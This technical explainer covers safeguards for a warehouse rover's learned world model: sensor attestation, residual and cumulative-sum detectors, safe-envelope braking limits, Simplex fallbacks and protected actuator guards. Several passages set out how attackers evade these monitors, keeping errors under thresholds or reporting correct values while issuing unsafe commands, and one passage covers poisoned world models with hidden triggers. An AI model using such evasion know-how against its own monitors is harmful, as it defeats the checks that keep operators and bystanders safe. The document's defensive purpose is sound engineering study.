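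A PUF identifies a chip, and the chip is only part of the device. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi note that a device can contain authentic chips and still be compromised through a partial modification. If someone connects a different range sensor to the rover's genuine signing chip, the signatures will still be valid.

### From trusted sensors to proofs of execution

The early proposals were about phones. An app or online service might need evidence that a photo or GPS position was genuine, because the phone's owner might have a reason to fake it. In *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing*, Dua, Bulusu and colleagues addressed this problem for measurements collected from the public. They used a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that holds keys and signs data.

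Saroiu and Wolman (2010), in *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, describe two designs. The first needs no special hardware beyond a TPM and uses a virtual machine to isolate the software that reads the sensor. The second has the sensor sign its own readings, which is more secure but requires new hardware. Two years later, Liu and Saroiu's team chose a software design because sensors sell at low margins and manufacturers might not pay for the extra logic.

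Signing one 48-byte GPS reading on the researchers' ARM board took 46 milliseconds, during which the warehouse rover would travel about 2 centimetres. They attributed the slow signing to an unoptimised routine and a disabled cache, and a better routine on the same hardware was more than four times as fast. Larger readings can also be signed without much slowdown. *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) describes an earlier camera system in which signing lowered the frame rate by only half a frame per second.

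Attestation in these designs shows that the right code is in memory, but not that this code ran or produced the reading. Malware could make up a distance and still pass attestation by leaving the genuine sensor program untouched. In *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019) described a system that proves the code ran and produced the reading, for processors with a few kilobytes of memory. They published the system as APEX in 2020.

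APEX adds a circuit that watches the processor and controls a single bit, called EXEC, that no software can write. The bit becomes 1 when the sensor program starts at its first instruction. It drops back to 0 if anything interrupts the program, if the program exits early, or if another device accesses memory directly during the run. It also drops to 0 if anything changes the program or its output before the device has computed the proof. The proof is

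$$H = \mathrm{HMAC}\big(\mathrm{KDF}(K, n),\ \text{code},\ \text{output},\ \text{metadata}\big)$$

Here $K$ is a secret key that the device shares with the verifier, and KDF derives a one-time key from $K$ and the challenge $n$. HMAC is a checksum that only a holder of the key can compute. The metadata contain EXEC, the challenge and the memory addresses of the code and output. The verifier computes its own checksum from the code it expects, the output it received and EXEC = 1, and accepts the output if the two checksums match.

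The sensor program must also run after each challenge arrives. Otherwise, malware could run the genuine program while the aisle was empty, leave EXEC at 1, wait for a challenge and then request a proof that paired the new challenge with the old reading. APEX prevents this by setting EXEC to 0 whenever anything writes to the memory that holds the challenge.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues demonstrated APEX on a fire sensor that measured temperature and humidity and reported by radio. The program specifies which input pin it reads, so the proof also shows that the value came from that pin. Together with the attestation system underneath it, APEX added about 6% to the processor's registers and about 16% to its lookup tables (small blocks of configurable logic). It reserved a little over two kilobytes of memory.

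Delay is the larger problem for a moving machine. On an 8 MHz processor, computing a proof took about 900 milliseconds in the worst case, when code and output filled all eight kilobytes of program memory. The rover would cover 45 centimetres in that time, half the distance to the pallet. Computing time grows in proportion to the amount of code and data, so a short distance-reading routine would need only a small fraction of the 900 milliseconds.

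APEX does not check the program for bugs. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) notes that APEX, by default, offers no security against attacks that redirect a genuine program while it runs. But a developer can realistically check every line of a program that reads one pin and stores one number.

### Taking software out of the path

Noori and Shepherd go further by removing the driver. Their prototype connects a small processor on a reprogrammable chip to an accelerometer. Trusted start-up code configures the sensor, then flips a switch that nothing can reverse until the next reset. From then on, a fixed circuit controls the sensor. Software can request a reading, but it cannot see the raw data or change the settings.

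The circuit encrypts each reading and adds an authentication tag, which turns four bytes of data into a 24-byte packet. Untrusted software can carry the packet through ordinary memory. A new processor instruction decrypts the packet and returns the reading only if the tag is correct. If the check fails, the instruction returns zero. Because zero can also be a genuine reading, the monitor has to check a status flag as well.

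A protected reading took 51.9 microseconds, of which the encryption and decryption engines accounted for 0.3. The sensor's slow bus accounted for nearly all the rest. The system handled 5.3% more readings per second than an unprotected version, but the comparison is not quite fair because the unprotected version used software to fetch each byte. Noori and Shepherd did not test a fixed circuit without encryption.

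The design requires more chip area and power. It needed 2.6 times as many lookup tables as the plain processor, and estimated power rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts, though power was not measured on the board. A larger processor would accommodate the extra logic more easily.

The prototype protects against replay less well than a challenge would. Each packet has a sequence number, tied to a random value that changes at every reset, and the processor accepts only numbers higher than the last one. Noori and Shepherd acknowledge that this proves the order of the readings but not their age. On the rover, malicious software could request 200 readings while the aisle is empty, which would take about a hundredth of a second, and then hand them over one at a time. A monitor that checked 20 times a second would accept old readings for ten seconds. Noori and Shepherd list a limit on age as future work.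 A fresh challenge in each request would also prevent this, but it would require letting the monitor send data to the sensor circuit.

The tests on the chip covered packets with altered tags and packets with missing parts. For replay, Noori and Shepherd rely on an argument from the design.

### Signing at the source or after arrival

In this prototype, protection starts where the wires enter the chip. Noori and Shepherd assume that the accelerometer and its wiring, among other parts, are sound. If somebody cuts the wires and connects a device that imitates the sensor, the circuit will encrypt and authenticate the false values. Liu and Saroiu's GPS system has the same weakness, and it also depends on a trusted driver.

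A sensor that signs its own readings also protects them from tampering on the wires, but every sensor then needs a key and the logic to use it. In the prototype, the encryption engine on the sensor side took about three-quarters as many lookup tables as the entire plain processor. That is a lot to add to a cheap range sensor, though a slower engine would be smaller. Maintenance also gets harder, because a technician who replaces a broken bumper sensor has to register the new one's key with the monitor.

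Signing at the source also causes problems when software needs to process the data. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues give the example of a photo whose signature becomes invalid when an app crops it. The processing program then has to run in its own protected environment and vouch for the result. A distance reading needs little processing, so it suits this approach better than a camera image.

The warehouse rover may not need signatures, because its sensor cable bypasses the main computer. A metal conduit around the cable might protect the readings as well as cryptography would. Signatures become necessary if the cable goes through the main computer, or if the sensor shares a bus with other devices. They are hard to avoid in a chemical plant, where a pressure sensor may be hundreds of metres from the program that uses its readings.

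### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the monitor receives the full message $(d, v, s, h, n, t)$ with a valid signature. If the key is still secret and the hardware works as designed, the monitor can conclude that device $d$, running the code with fingerprint $h$ under settings $s$, reported the value $v$ in answer to challenge $n$ at time $t$ by the device's clock. The monitor also needs a rule like the one in APEX to conclude that the measurement itself came after the challenge.

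A valid signature does not prove that $v$ is true. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues mention a lighter held next to a thermometer, which produces a false temperature with a valid signature. Malikussaid and Sutiyo note that a compromised sensor can correctly sign false data. An accident can have the same effect. If a forklift knocks the rover's bumper sensor so that it points at the ceiling, the sensor will report several metres of clear space, and every report will pass the check.

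*Proof-Carrying Sensing* (2017) proposes using the physical world as the challenge, since a remote attacker cannot fake properties such as proximity or cause and effect. On the rover, the monitor might brake lightly and check that the distance to the pallet shrinks more slowly. Neither a recording nor a sensor pointing at the ceiling would show that change.

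## How does a check decide that the model is wrong?

Even with a reliable range reading, the rover's safety monitor needs a rule for when to overrule the world model. One kind of rule compares the reading with the model's prediction and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The other kind doesn't use the prediction and checks only whether the rover could still stop in time, given the measured distance and the command it is about to carry out.

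### Comparing a prediction with a measurement

With $y(t)$ for the measured value and $\hat{y}(t)$ for the model's prediction of it, the residual is

$$r(t) = y(t) - \hat{y}(t)$$

If the bumper sensor reads 1.5 metres and the world model reports 4 metres of free path, the residual is −2.5 metres.

The builder has to train a small extra network to convert the world model's internal state into a figure in metres. This network makes its own errors, which add to the residual even when the world model is right.

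The simplest test raises an alarm whenever the size of the residual exceeds a fixed threshold. Most of the methods reviewed in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) work this way. In industrial plants, the prediction usually comes from physical equations or from a simple model fitted to past data. Engineers choose the threshold to give a particular rate of false alarms, as *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) explains. If the rover's residual normally follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, a threshold of 11.7 centimetres will produce about one false alarm in 10,000 readings.

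Real residuals often don't follow a bell curve. According to *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), real sensor data frequently have heavy tails, which means that large errors turn up more often than the curve predicts. A threshold calculated from the curve is then wrong. The paper instead sets the threshold at a percentile of residuals recorded when nobody was attacking. To see about 100 errors of a size that occurs once in 10,000 readings, the rover's builder would need a million readings. At 50 readings a second, that takes about five and a half hours of driving, in conditions like those where the rover will work.

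### Adding up small errors

Suppose the builder allows for heavy tails by raising the threshold to 30 centimetres, and the world model then consistently reports 10 centimetres too much free space. The fixed test will hardly ever react, because it treats each reading separately. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

$$S(t) = \max\big(0,\ S(t-1) + |r(t)| - b\big), \qquad S(0) = 0$$

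The test raises an alarm when $S$ passes a chosen level, then resets $S$ to zero. The allowance $b$ is slightly larger than the usual size of the residual, so that ordinary noise doesn't make $S$ climb. With an allowance of 5 centimetres and an alarm level of 50, a steady error of 10 centimetres adds 5 to $S$ at each reading. $S$ passes 50 at the eleventh reading, after 0.22 seconds. A residual of 2.5 metres sets off the alarm at the first reading. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) says that using past measurements this way helps most against small, persistent attacks.

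An error that stays below the allowance never raises an alarm. If the residual is 4 centimetres at every reading, each step adds 4 and subtracts 5, and the maximum in the formula keeps the total at zero. An allowance below 4 centimetres would catch this error, but ordinary noise would also raise the total more often. The alarm level involves a similar compromise. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that a low level causes frequent false alarms and a high one leaves attacks undetected.

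A check can also look for a pattern in the errors and ignore their size. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a detector that searches for behaviour too regular to be random. Pure noise puts the residual above zero about as often as below it, so 20 readings in a row on the same side of zero would occur by chance only about once in half a million tries. An error of 4 centimetres could easily produce such a run, but so could a bumper sensor mounted 4 centimetres too far back, and the rover shouldn't stop for that.

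### Attackers who know the test

Urbina and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls a sensor and knows the defender's model, test and alarm level. Against a fixed threshold, this attacker always reports the predicted value plus the largest error the threshold permits. Against a cumulative sum, the attacker can push the total up to the alarm level once, and from then on can add only the allowance $b$ at each step. Both attacks are designed to avoid the alarm, so the detection rate is zero at any setting. They therefore measured how far an undetected attacker could push the physical process in a given time, and weighed this against the average time between false alarms.

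The experiments used a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage pumps acid into the water to keep its pH close to 7, and a pH below 5 would damage the filters downstream. The first attacks were not designed to avoid detection. One faked a high pH reading so that the acid pump kept running, and both a fixed threshold and a cumulative sum raised the alarm. Another made the pump ignore "off" commands while reporting that it was off, and only the cumulative sum raised the alarm.

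The stealthy attacks were harder to contain. With a linear model as the predictor, the attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without raising an alarm. With the most detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes, but no setting prevented it indefinitely.

In another stage, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. The tank overflowed if the false level lagged by 0.3 metres. A fixed threshold prevented this only when it was so tight that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented it at a setting with a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That average is rough because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation, enough time for about three false alarms. The cumulative sum also limited the damage better than the fixed threshold on recorded data from a working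 water facility and, at all but the tightest settings, in a simulated power grid.

*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) cites earlier proofs from control theory that an attacker who knows the system's dynamics can construct attacks that standard residuals do not reveal at all. In some systems, the defender's estimate of the plant's state can drift from its true value while the residual stays within its permitted range, as *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) classifies linear systems by whether a stealthy attack can make the estimation error grow without limit.

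A second, unrelated predictor makes attacks harder to hide. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that attacks built to evade a conventional detector were much less successful at evading one based on TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model. The finding provides little evidence about attacks built to evade both detectors.

In most of this work, the attacker falsifies the sensor and the defender relies on the model. The rover's designers instead trust the sensor and check the model, which limits what a stealthy error can do. If the sensor is right and the model's reported distance stays within 5 centimetres of the reading, the report is never more than 5 centimetres wrong, and the builder can cover that with 5 centimetres of extra braking distance. Each comparison uses a new measurement, so the error cannot build up over time as it could in the water tank,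 where false readings fed into later predictions.

But an attacker who controls the rover's main computer has an easier way past the test. The computer can report the correct distance to the monitor and drive into the pallet anyway. The residual will stay close to zero until the collision. Because the residual tests only what the model reports, the monitor also has to test the command.

### The safe envelope

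The safe envelope is the set of measured states and commands within which the system can still be brought to a safe condition. For the rover, this means being able to stop before it reaches the nearest object. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$, braking deceleration $a$ and sensor error $e$, the rover needs a distance of

$$d_{\min} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

At 2 metres per second, the rover travels 0.4 metres during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes another 1.0 metre, for a total of 1.4 metres. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the override has to act when the reading falls to 1.5 metres. This calculation does not use the world model's report of 4 metres of free path. If the monitor waited until the reading was 0.9 metres, the rover would still be moving at about 1.4 metres per second when it hit the pallet.

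The limit depends heavily on speed, because the braking distance grows with its square:

| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Sensor error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.06 m | 0.10 m | 0.26 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 0.10 m | 0.55 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.40 m | 1.00 m | 0.10 m | 1.50 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.25 m | 0.10 m | 2.95 m |

The monitor should check the proposed command as well as the current state. Suppose the rover is moving at 1 metre per second with 1.2 metres of clear floor ahead. At that speed it needs only 0.55 metres. If the main controller now commands 2 metres per second, the rover will soon need 1.5 metres, which is more than it has. The monitor should reject that command even though the rover is safe at the moment.

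The monitor also needs the rover's speed, and it cannot rely on the main computer for it. It could calculate speed from the change in distance, but if two successive readings are each off by 0.1 metres in opposite directions, the result is off by 10 metres per second. Over half a second, the same errors put it off by only 0.4 metres per second, but the estimate takes longer. Alternatively, the monitor could always assume the rover's top speed. If that is 2 metres per second, though, the rover could never come closer than 1.5 metres to a shelf, even when moving slowly, so it would be useless for fetching bins. In practice, the monitor probably needs a protected wheel-speed sensor too.

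Some envelopes need no arithmetic. *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, a chapter that Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues submitted in response to a US government request for comments in 2024, proposes dividing a machine's operation into modes and listing the commands permitted in each. On a ship, the list for steaming would exclude dropping the anchor, and the list for port would exclude travelling faster than five knots. A small program can enforce such a list without predicting anything.

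The rover's envelope also rests on a model, though a very small one. It assumes that the rover's brakes slow it at 2 metres per second squared. On a wet floor they might manage half of that, and the distance limit at 2 metres per second would need to rise from 1.5 to 2.5 metres. It also assumes that the object is standing still. Stopping takes 1.2 seconds, and a forklift approaching at 1 metre per second would cover 1.2 metres in that time. Mertoguno and colleagues warn that every model holds only within a region of operation, and that engineers often ignore this in practice. An engineer can list the assumptions in the rover's formula and test each one on the warehouse floor, which nobody can do with the weights of a world model. However, the formula covers only collisions with what is straight ahead, and some hazards do not appear in any sensor's readings.

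A monitor can also have more than one threshold. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that estimates the probability of entering an unsafe region and can respond at different thresholds with a warning, a request for more data or a corrective action. In the paper's main example, a simulated drone has to stay out of no-fly zones. The drone keeps its GPS off to save power, but can turn it on when its position becomes doubtful.

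On the rover, the residual could provide the early warning. If the world model misses the pallet and calculates the free path as extending to a wall 2.5 metres behind it, the residual is −2.5 metres from the moment the sensor detects the pallet. If the sensor detects it at 3 metres, the monitor has 0.75 seconds to slow the rover before it reaches the braking limit. If the attacker reports correct distances, the residual gives no early warning, but the braking limit still applies.

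### False alarms and delay

Suppose one reading in 10,000 wrongly shows a clear aisle as blocked. The sensor delivers 50 readings a second, so the rover would brake unnecessarily every 200 seconds on average. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the time between false alarms because a low error rate per reading can still mean many false alarms in a shift.

One remedy is to brake only after three bad readings in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three together is one in a trillion, and the rover would drive for centuries before a false stop. The two extra readings take 0.04 seconds. At 2 metres per second, the rover travels 0.08 metres in that time, so the limit has to rise from 1.5 to 1.58 metres.

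According to Mertoguno and colleagues, controllers typically complete a cycle ten to a hundred times faster than the machinery responds, so a monitor can often take several readings before the machine has moved very far.

Errors often come in groups. If the rover used a laser range sensor, fog at the door of a cold store could produce the same false distance in reading after reading. Suppose one reading in 10,000 is wrong, as before, but each wrong reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Errors then come in bursts averaging ten readings, about one burst every 33 minutes. Multiplying the probabilities together would predict almost no false stops, because it treats the errors as independent. But four bursts in five last for at least three readings, so waiting for three in a row only increases the average time between false stops from 33 minutes to 41, which is little benefit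 for the extra 0.08 metres of travel.

The rule can also cause the rover to miss a real obstacle. If the wrapping on a pallet absorbs every third ultrasonic pulse, the sensor never produces three close readings in a row, and the rover doesn't brake. Requiring three close readings out of the last five would fix this case but cause somewhat more false alarms.

How many false alarms a builder can accept depends on what the machine does in response. A needless stop delays the rover by a few seconds, but suddenly closing a valve in a chemical plant can raise the pressure upstream. Duracz and colleagues note that needless corrections can make a stable system unstable. In earlier work, some of Urbina's team had a plant ignore its sensors after an alarm and run on estimates alone. They focused on ensuring that switching to estimates after a false alarm could never make the plant unsafe. Any fallback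 controller must meet the same requirement, which is easier if the machine can stand still.

### Which side is wrong?

A large residual shows that the sensor and the model disagree, but not which one is at fault. If the sensor reads 1.5 metres and the model reports 4, the camera may have missed a pallet, or a strip of packing tape may be hanging in front of the bumper. Mertoguno and colleagues list flaws, damage, disruption and attacks among the possible causes of a discrepancy, and its size usually doesn't show which one is responsible.

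Giving the sensor precedence is therefore a design assumption. It is reasonable for the rover because the range sensor is simpler and better protected than the world model, so it can fail unnoticed in fewer ways. A collision would also do more harm than an unnecessary stop. Neither reason necessarily applies to other machines. On a motorway, for instance, braking hard for an object that isn't there can cause a crash.

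The assumption can also be narrower. The monitor needs to be able to stop the rover, but not to override the main controller's decision to brake. If the sensor reads 9 metres and the world model reports a person at half a metre, the main controller brakes and the monitor does not intervene. The sensor then takes precedence only when it reports less space than the model does. If the sensor reports too much space, the monitor's protection is lost, but the controller still brakes when the model reports a nearby obstacle. Further sensors could help settle a disagreement, but they also introduce problems.

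### Detection by surprise

It is possible to look for trouble without an extra sensor. A model such as DreamerV3 makes two estimates of its internal state at each step. The first uses only the history $h_t$, before the new image arrives, and the second also uses the new image $x_t$. The distance between them is a measure of surprise:

$$\text{surprise} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\ \|\ p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]$$

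Here $p$ is the estimate before the image and $q$ is the estimate after it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026) found in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* that surprise rose with the amount of noise they added to the images. For machines with several sensors, they use surprise to choose which inputs to ignore. For a machine with one camera, they use a related measure, the model's error in reconstructing the image. If this error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the system tries to clean up the image and tests it again. If the image fails again, the system discards it and continues from its predicted state until it accepts a later image.

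In a simulated driving task on a four-lane road, this method scored highest under every type of noise tested, including glare and jitter. It also improved video that Cosmos generated from distorted input, raising an overall quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. These results are relevant to problems such as a dirty lens, but the experiments used only accidental kinds of noise in simulation and did not include attacks.

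The method favors the model over the camera, which is the reverse of the rover's design. Relying on the prediction makes sense if glare briefly wipes out the image. But if a pallet falls into the aisle, the new image may also be surprising, and a system that discards it will continue along an aisle it predicts to be empty. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that predictions drift from reality while the system ignores its camera, and they suggest that the machine could take a precaution in the meantime, such as pulling over.

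The grey pallet on the grey floor produces no surprise, because the encoder maps the new image to the same empty-aisle representation that the model predicted. The range sensor would still read 1.5 metres.

A poisoned model might not stand out either. Riaño and colleagues measured the same kind of surprise on clean images and got a median of 19.4 for their poisoned models and 17.2 for the clean ones, with overlapping ranges. The method might do better when the trigger is in view. The model then reconstructs the image from the attacker's chosen state $z^*$, so the reconstruction should look quite unlike the real scene, and the system might discard the image before it affects the controller. Neither team tested this. But the attacker who supplies the encoder also supplies the network that reconstructs the image, and could try to train both to keep the error small.

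## How can protected hardware stop a dangerous command?

When the rover's safety monitor finds a command unsafe, it must keep that command from reaching the motors, and another controller must take over. Engineers worked out how to switch between controllers in the 1990s, for a problem unrelated to attackers. Protected hardware adds a way to enforce the switch when the main computer is hostile.

### The Simplex architecture

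The Simplex architecture combines a main controller that may be too complex to verify with a safety monitor and a fallback controller like the rover's. The fallback performs less well but is simple enough to verify.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to upgrade software in a running plant. It describes a factory where researchers had found a better process and tested it on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to change them had stopped production.

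The usual protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. This makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgraded ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new program has a bug, the plant fails.

Simplex instead lets two programs give different commands, as long as both keep the plant safe. Sha and colleagues distinguish safety specifications, which rule out states that cause damage or injury, from performance specifications, such as a fast response. The fallback only has to meet the safety specifications. They compare the fallback to an airliner's oxygen mask, which keeps passengers alive but doesn't replace the pressurised cabin. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, treats Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system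 has the safety of one and the features of the other.

The rule for switching can be precise. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe, and let $F(x, u)$ be all the states that could follow within one control period if the machine is in state $x$ and carries out command $u$. The monitor accepts $u$ only if

$$F(x, u) \subseteq R$$

If the machine starts in $R$, every accepted command keeps it in $R$, so when the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes over from a state it can handle. For the rover, $R$ corresponds to the safe envelope described earlier, and the fallback is the brake.

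This argument holds however the main controller chose $u$, even if the controller is learned or hijacked. It does assume that the measured state is right, that $F$ includes everything that could happen, that the fallback works, and that the main controller cannot interfere with the monitor. The last assumption was reasonable for software with accidental bugs, but an attacker who controls the main computer could rewrite the monitor or send commands straight to the motors.

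### Exclusive control of the actuator

Protected hardware can stop a dangerous command if only the protected side can write to the actuator. On a processor with TrustZone, the motor's control registers appear as memory addresses, and the hardware can refuse access to them from the normal world. The main controller then has to send its proposed command to the monitor, which writes either that command or a substitute to the motor.

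The control has to cover every route to the motor. If the rover's motor driver also accepts commands through a wireless service link, an attacker can use that link to bypass the monitor. The driver's settings need the same protection, because a command for 1 metre per second is no longer safe if someone has changed the scale so that the wheels turn twice as fast.

Hasan and Mohan built an early version of such a check, Contego-TEE, and described it in *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019). A dispatcher in the Linux kernel intercepts each command and passes it to a checker in the secure world. The checker confirms that the program has permission to use the actuator and that the command suits the machine's measured state. It also limits how many commands a program can send in each period.

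The checker was tested on a small commercial rover that followed a line on the floor. The sensor reading showed whether the rover should turn left, turn right or drive straight. When injected code sent a command to switch off one motor, the unprotected rover stopped making progress. With the checker running, the secure world sent the correct command and the rover continued along the line. In a second test, malicious code sent a burst of requests to increase speed, and the checker discarded the extra requests.

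The checker could supply the correct command because three rules, which Hasan and Mohan extracted by hand from the manufacturer's code, described the whole task. Nobody can reduce a world model's plan to a few rules in this way. A monitor for the warehouse rover can detect an unsafe command, but it usually can't determine which aisle the rover should have taken.

The dispatcher's position is a weakness because the attacker Hasan and Mohan assume, who has administrator rights, may be able to change the Linux kernel, remove the dispatcher and write to the motors directly. Reserving the motors' bus for the secure world would prevent these direct writes.

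### CyFence and the anti-lock brake

*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete design for an anti-lock braking system, which keeps a car's wheels from locking by controlling their slip. Slip is the difference between the car's speed and the speed of the wheel's rim, divided by the car's speed. It is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. In the paper's model, the brakes work best at a slip of 0.12, so the controller uses that value as its target, or setpoint.

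The check relies on a result from control theory. If the control loop is stable and meets certain other conditions, its output approaches the setpoint between two exponential curves that engineers can calculate in advance:

$$\text{bounds}(t) = \text{setpoint} \pm e^{-\omega_n \xi t}$$

Here $t$ is the time since braking began, $\omega_n$ is the loop's natural frequency, which reflects how quickly it responds, and $\xi$ is its damping, which reflects how quickly oscillations die out. If $\omega_n \xi$ is 5 per second, the slip may differ from the setpoint by up to 1 at the start, 0.37 after 0.2 seconds and 0.08 after half a second. Every slip from 0 to 1 is within the initial bounds, so the check cannot detect anything until they narrow.

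As written, the bounds keep narrowing towards zero, but on a real brake they would need a minimum width to allow for sensor noise and changes in the road. Longari and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified calculation leaves out uncertainty about the car's behaviour and point to methods that could include it.

Three pieces of software run on the protected side. The first receives the sensor readings and stores the controller's design parameters. The second checks that the controller has delivered its output on time and that the slip is within the bounds. The third handles recovery, in this case by switching to a second controller that the attacker cannot reach.

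The main controller stays outside the protected hardware. Moving it inside would make the trusted code larger and harder to verify, especially if the controller used machine learning. Every controller update would also have to change protected memory, which would give attackers another way in.

Longari and colleagues simulated a car that brakes from 35 metres per second to 5, the speed at which the anti-lock system switches off. In the attacks below, the attacker changed the setpoint:

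| Attacker's setpoint | Time to detection | Stopping distance without the check | Stopping distance with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (0.12) | – | 62.87 m | 62.87 m |
| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 63.63 m | 63.56 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 71.87 m | 64.20 m |
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 90.68 m | 63.87 m |

The check removed almost all the harm from the strongest attack, which would otherwise have added nearly 28 metres. With the check running, the medium attack did slightly more harm than the strongest one because its slip took longer to cross the bounds. The check took between 0.20 and 0.77 seconds to detect attacks on the controller's other parameters or its output.

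CyFence measures wheel slip, which results from the commands, so it can react only after a bad command has affected the wheel. That delay is tolerable for a brake that can recover within a metre or so, but the check would be less suitable for a machine whose first wrong movement does the damage. The simulated recovery was also a best case, because the backup was an unmodified copy of the main controller and performed just as well.

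The team timed the check on a TrustZone development board that was not connected to any brakes. Switching into and out of the secure world took 12 microseconds. The check itself took 490 microseconds with a standard mathematics library, or 15 with a table of precomputed values. The total was therefore 502 or 27 microseconds in a 5-millisecond control loop. Longari and colleagues call both figures negligible, but the slower version uses a tenth of the available time, which may matter if the processor has other work to do.

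CyFence's check computes independently of the main controller and has its own authority to act, but it trusts the same sensor data from the vehicle's network. An attacker who can forge wheel-speed messages on that network can give both the same false slip value, and the wheels could lock while the calculated slip stays within its bounds.

It also misses any change that keeps the slip within the bounds. Longari and colleagues argue that such changes need no countermeasure because the brake still works properly. The attack with a setpoint of 0.1 supports this, since it went unnoticed for most of a second but added only 0.69 metres. But controlling slip is almost all an anti-lock brake does, whereas a robot arm in a laboratory could keep every joint within its bounds and still pick up the wrong bottle.

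### Checking only some of the commands

Switching into protected code is much slower on some machines. On a Raspberry Pi running Linux, Hasan and Mohan measured about 66 milliseconds for each switch, over 5,000 times as long as on the CyFence board. Most of the difference probably comes from the software that a request has to pass through. Their test rover missed its deadline when it checked every command because the switching was so slow.

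A 2023 system called SCATE checks a random selection of commands in each period. If it always checked the same ones, an attacker would falsify the others. SCATE chooses the selection probabilities by treating the problem as a game in which the designer commits to a strategy and the attacker responds with full knowledge of it. Designers can also give important commands more weight so that SCATE checks them more often.

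In one of their examples, a rover issues a left-wheel speed, a right-wheel speed and a steering command each period, but has time to check only two of them. It checks both speeds in 25% of periods, the right speed and steering in another 25%, and the left speed and steering in the remaining 50%. It therefore checks the right-wheel speed only half the time. An attacker who falsifies that speed in every period has about a 3% chance of going undetected for five periods, but each false command that the rover doesn't check reaches the wheel.

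Hasan and Mohan ran SCATE on the control software of four machines. The delays below are in addition to the time that a full check would need:

| Machine | Commands checked per period | Length of period | Average extra delay | Extra delay at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground rover | 2 of 4 | 200 ms | 1 period | 3 periods (0.6 s) |
| Drone flight controller | 2 of 5 | 200 ms | 2 periods | 8 periods (1.6 s) |
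| Robot arm | 2 of 4 | 250 ms | 3 periods | 12 periods (3.0 s) |
| Syringe pump | 3 of 7 | 300 ms | 2 periods | 8 periods (2.4 s) |

All four controllers met their deadlines with SCATE and missed them with full checking. SCATE used 30% to 47% less processor time than full checking, but 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as a controller with no checks. The study was about timing, so Hasan and Mohan used attacks the checker already had rules for and assumed it would always recognise them.

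The SCATE paper argues that physical inertia makes the detection delay acceptable. In its simulation, an attack switched off a drone's propellers at three points in a flight, and SCATE detected it each time within eight periods, before the drone had lost much height. Whether that is soon enough depends on the drone's altitude and the length of a period. The flight controller's period is 200 milliseconds, so eight periods last 1.6 seconds, and an object in free fall drops more than 12 metres in that time. Inertia offers even less protection with the syringe pump, because nobody can take back a dose that has entered a patient.

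Random checks work against attacks that need many false commands to succeed, but they are a poor fit for the warehouse rover, where one command to accelerate towards a pallet could use up the braking distance. As an alternative for future work, Hasan and Mohan suggest collecting several commands and switching to the secure world once to check them all. On their rover, this would probably leave enough time to check all four commands.

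### A guard in separate hardware

A monitor on its own circuit avoids the switching. Lerner's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Embedded Computing for Cyber-Physical Control* (2015), puts the monitor on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with configurable circuits. The monitor sits between an industrial controller and everything it communicates with, including its sensors and actuators. The controller's processor cannot access the monitor. Lerner compares it to a mechanical interlock, such as one that stops a machine from running while its door is open.

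The guard's circuits come from a C program, which Lerner analysed with formal methods (mathematical checks that a program meets its specification). Operators can adjust some of the guard's limits, but only through authenticated messages and within a fixed range. For instance, they could lower a motor's maximum speed for a delicate job but could not raise it above the built-in ceiling. Changing the guard's code requires physical access, which keeps out malicious updates but also makes mistakes in the code hard to correct.

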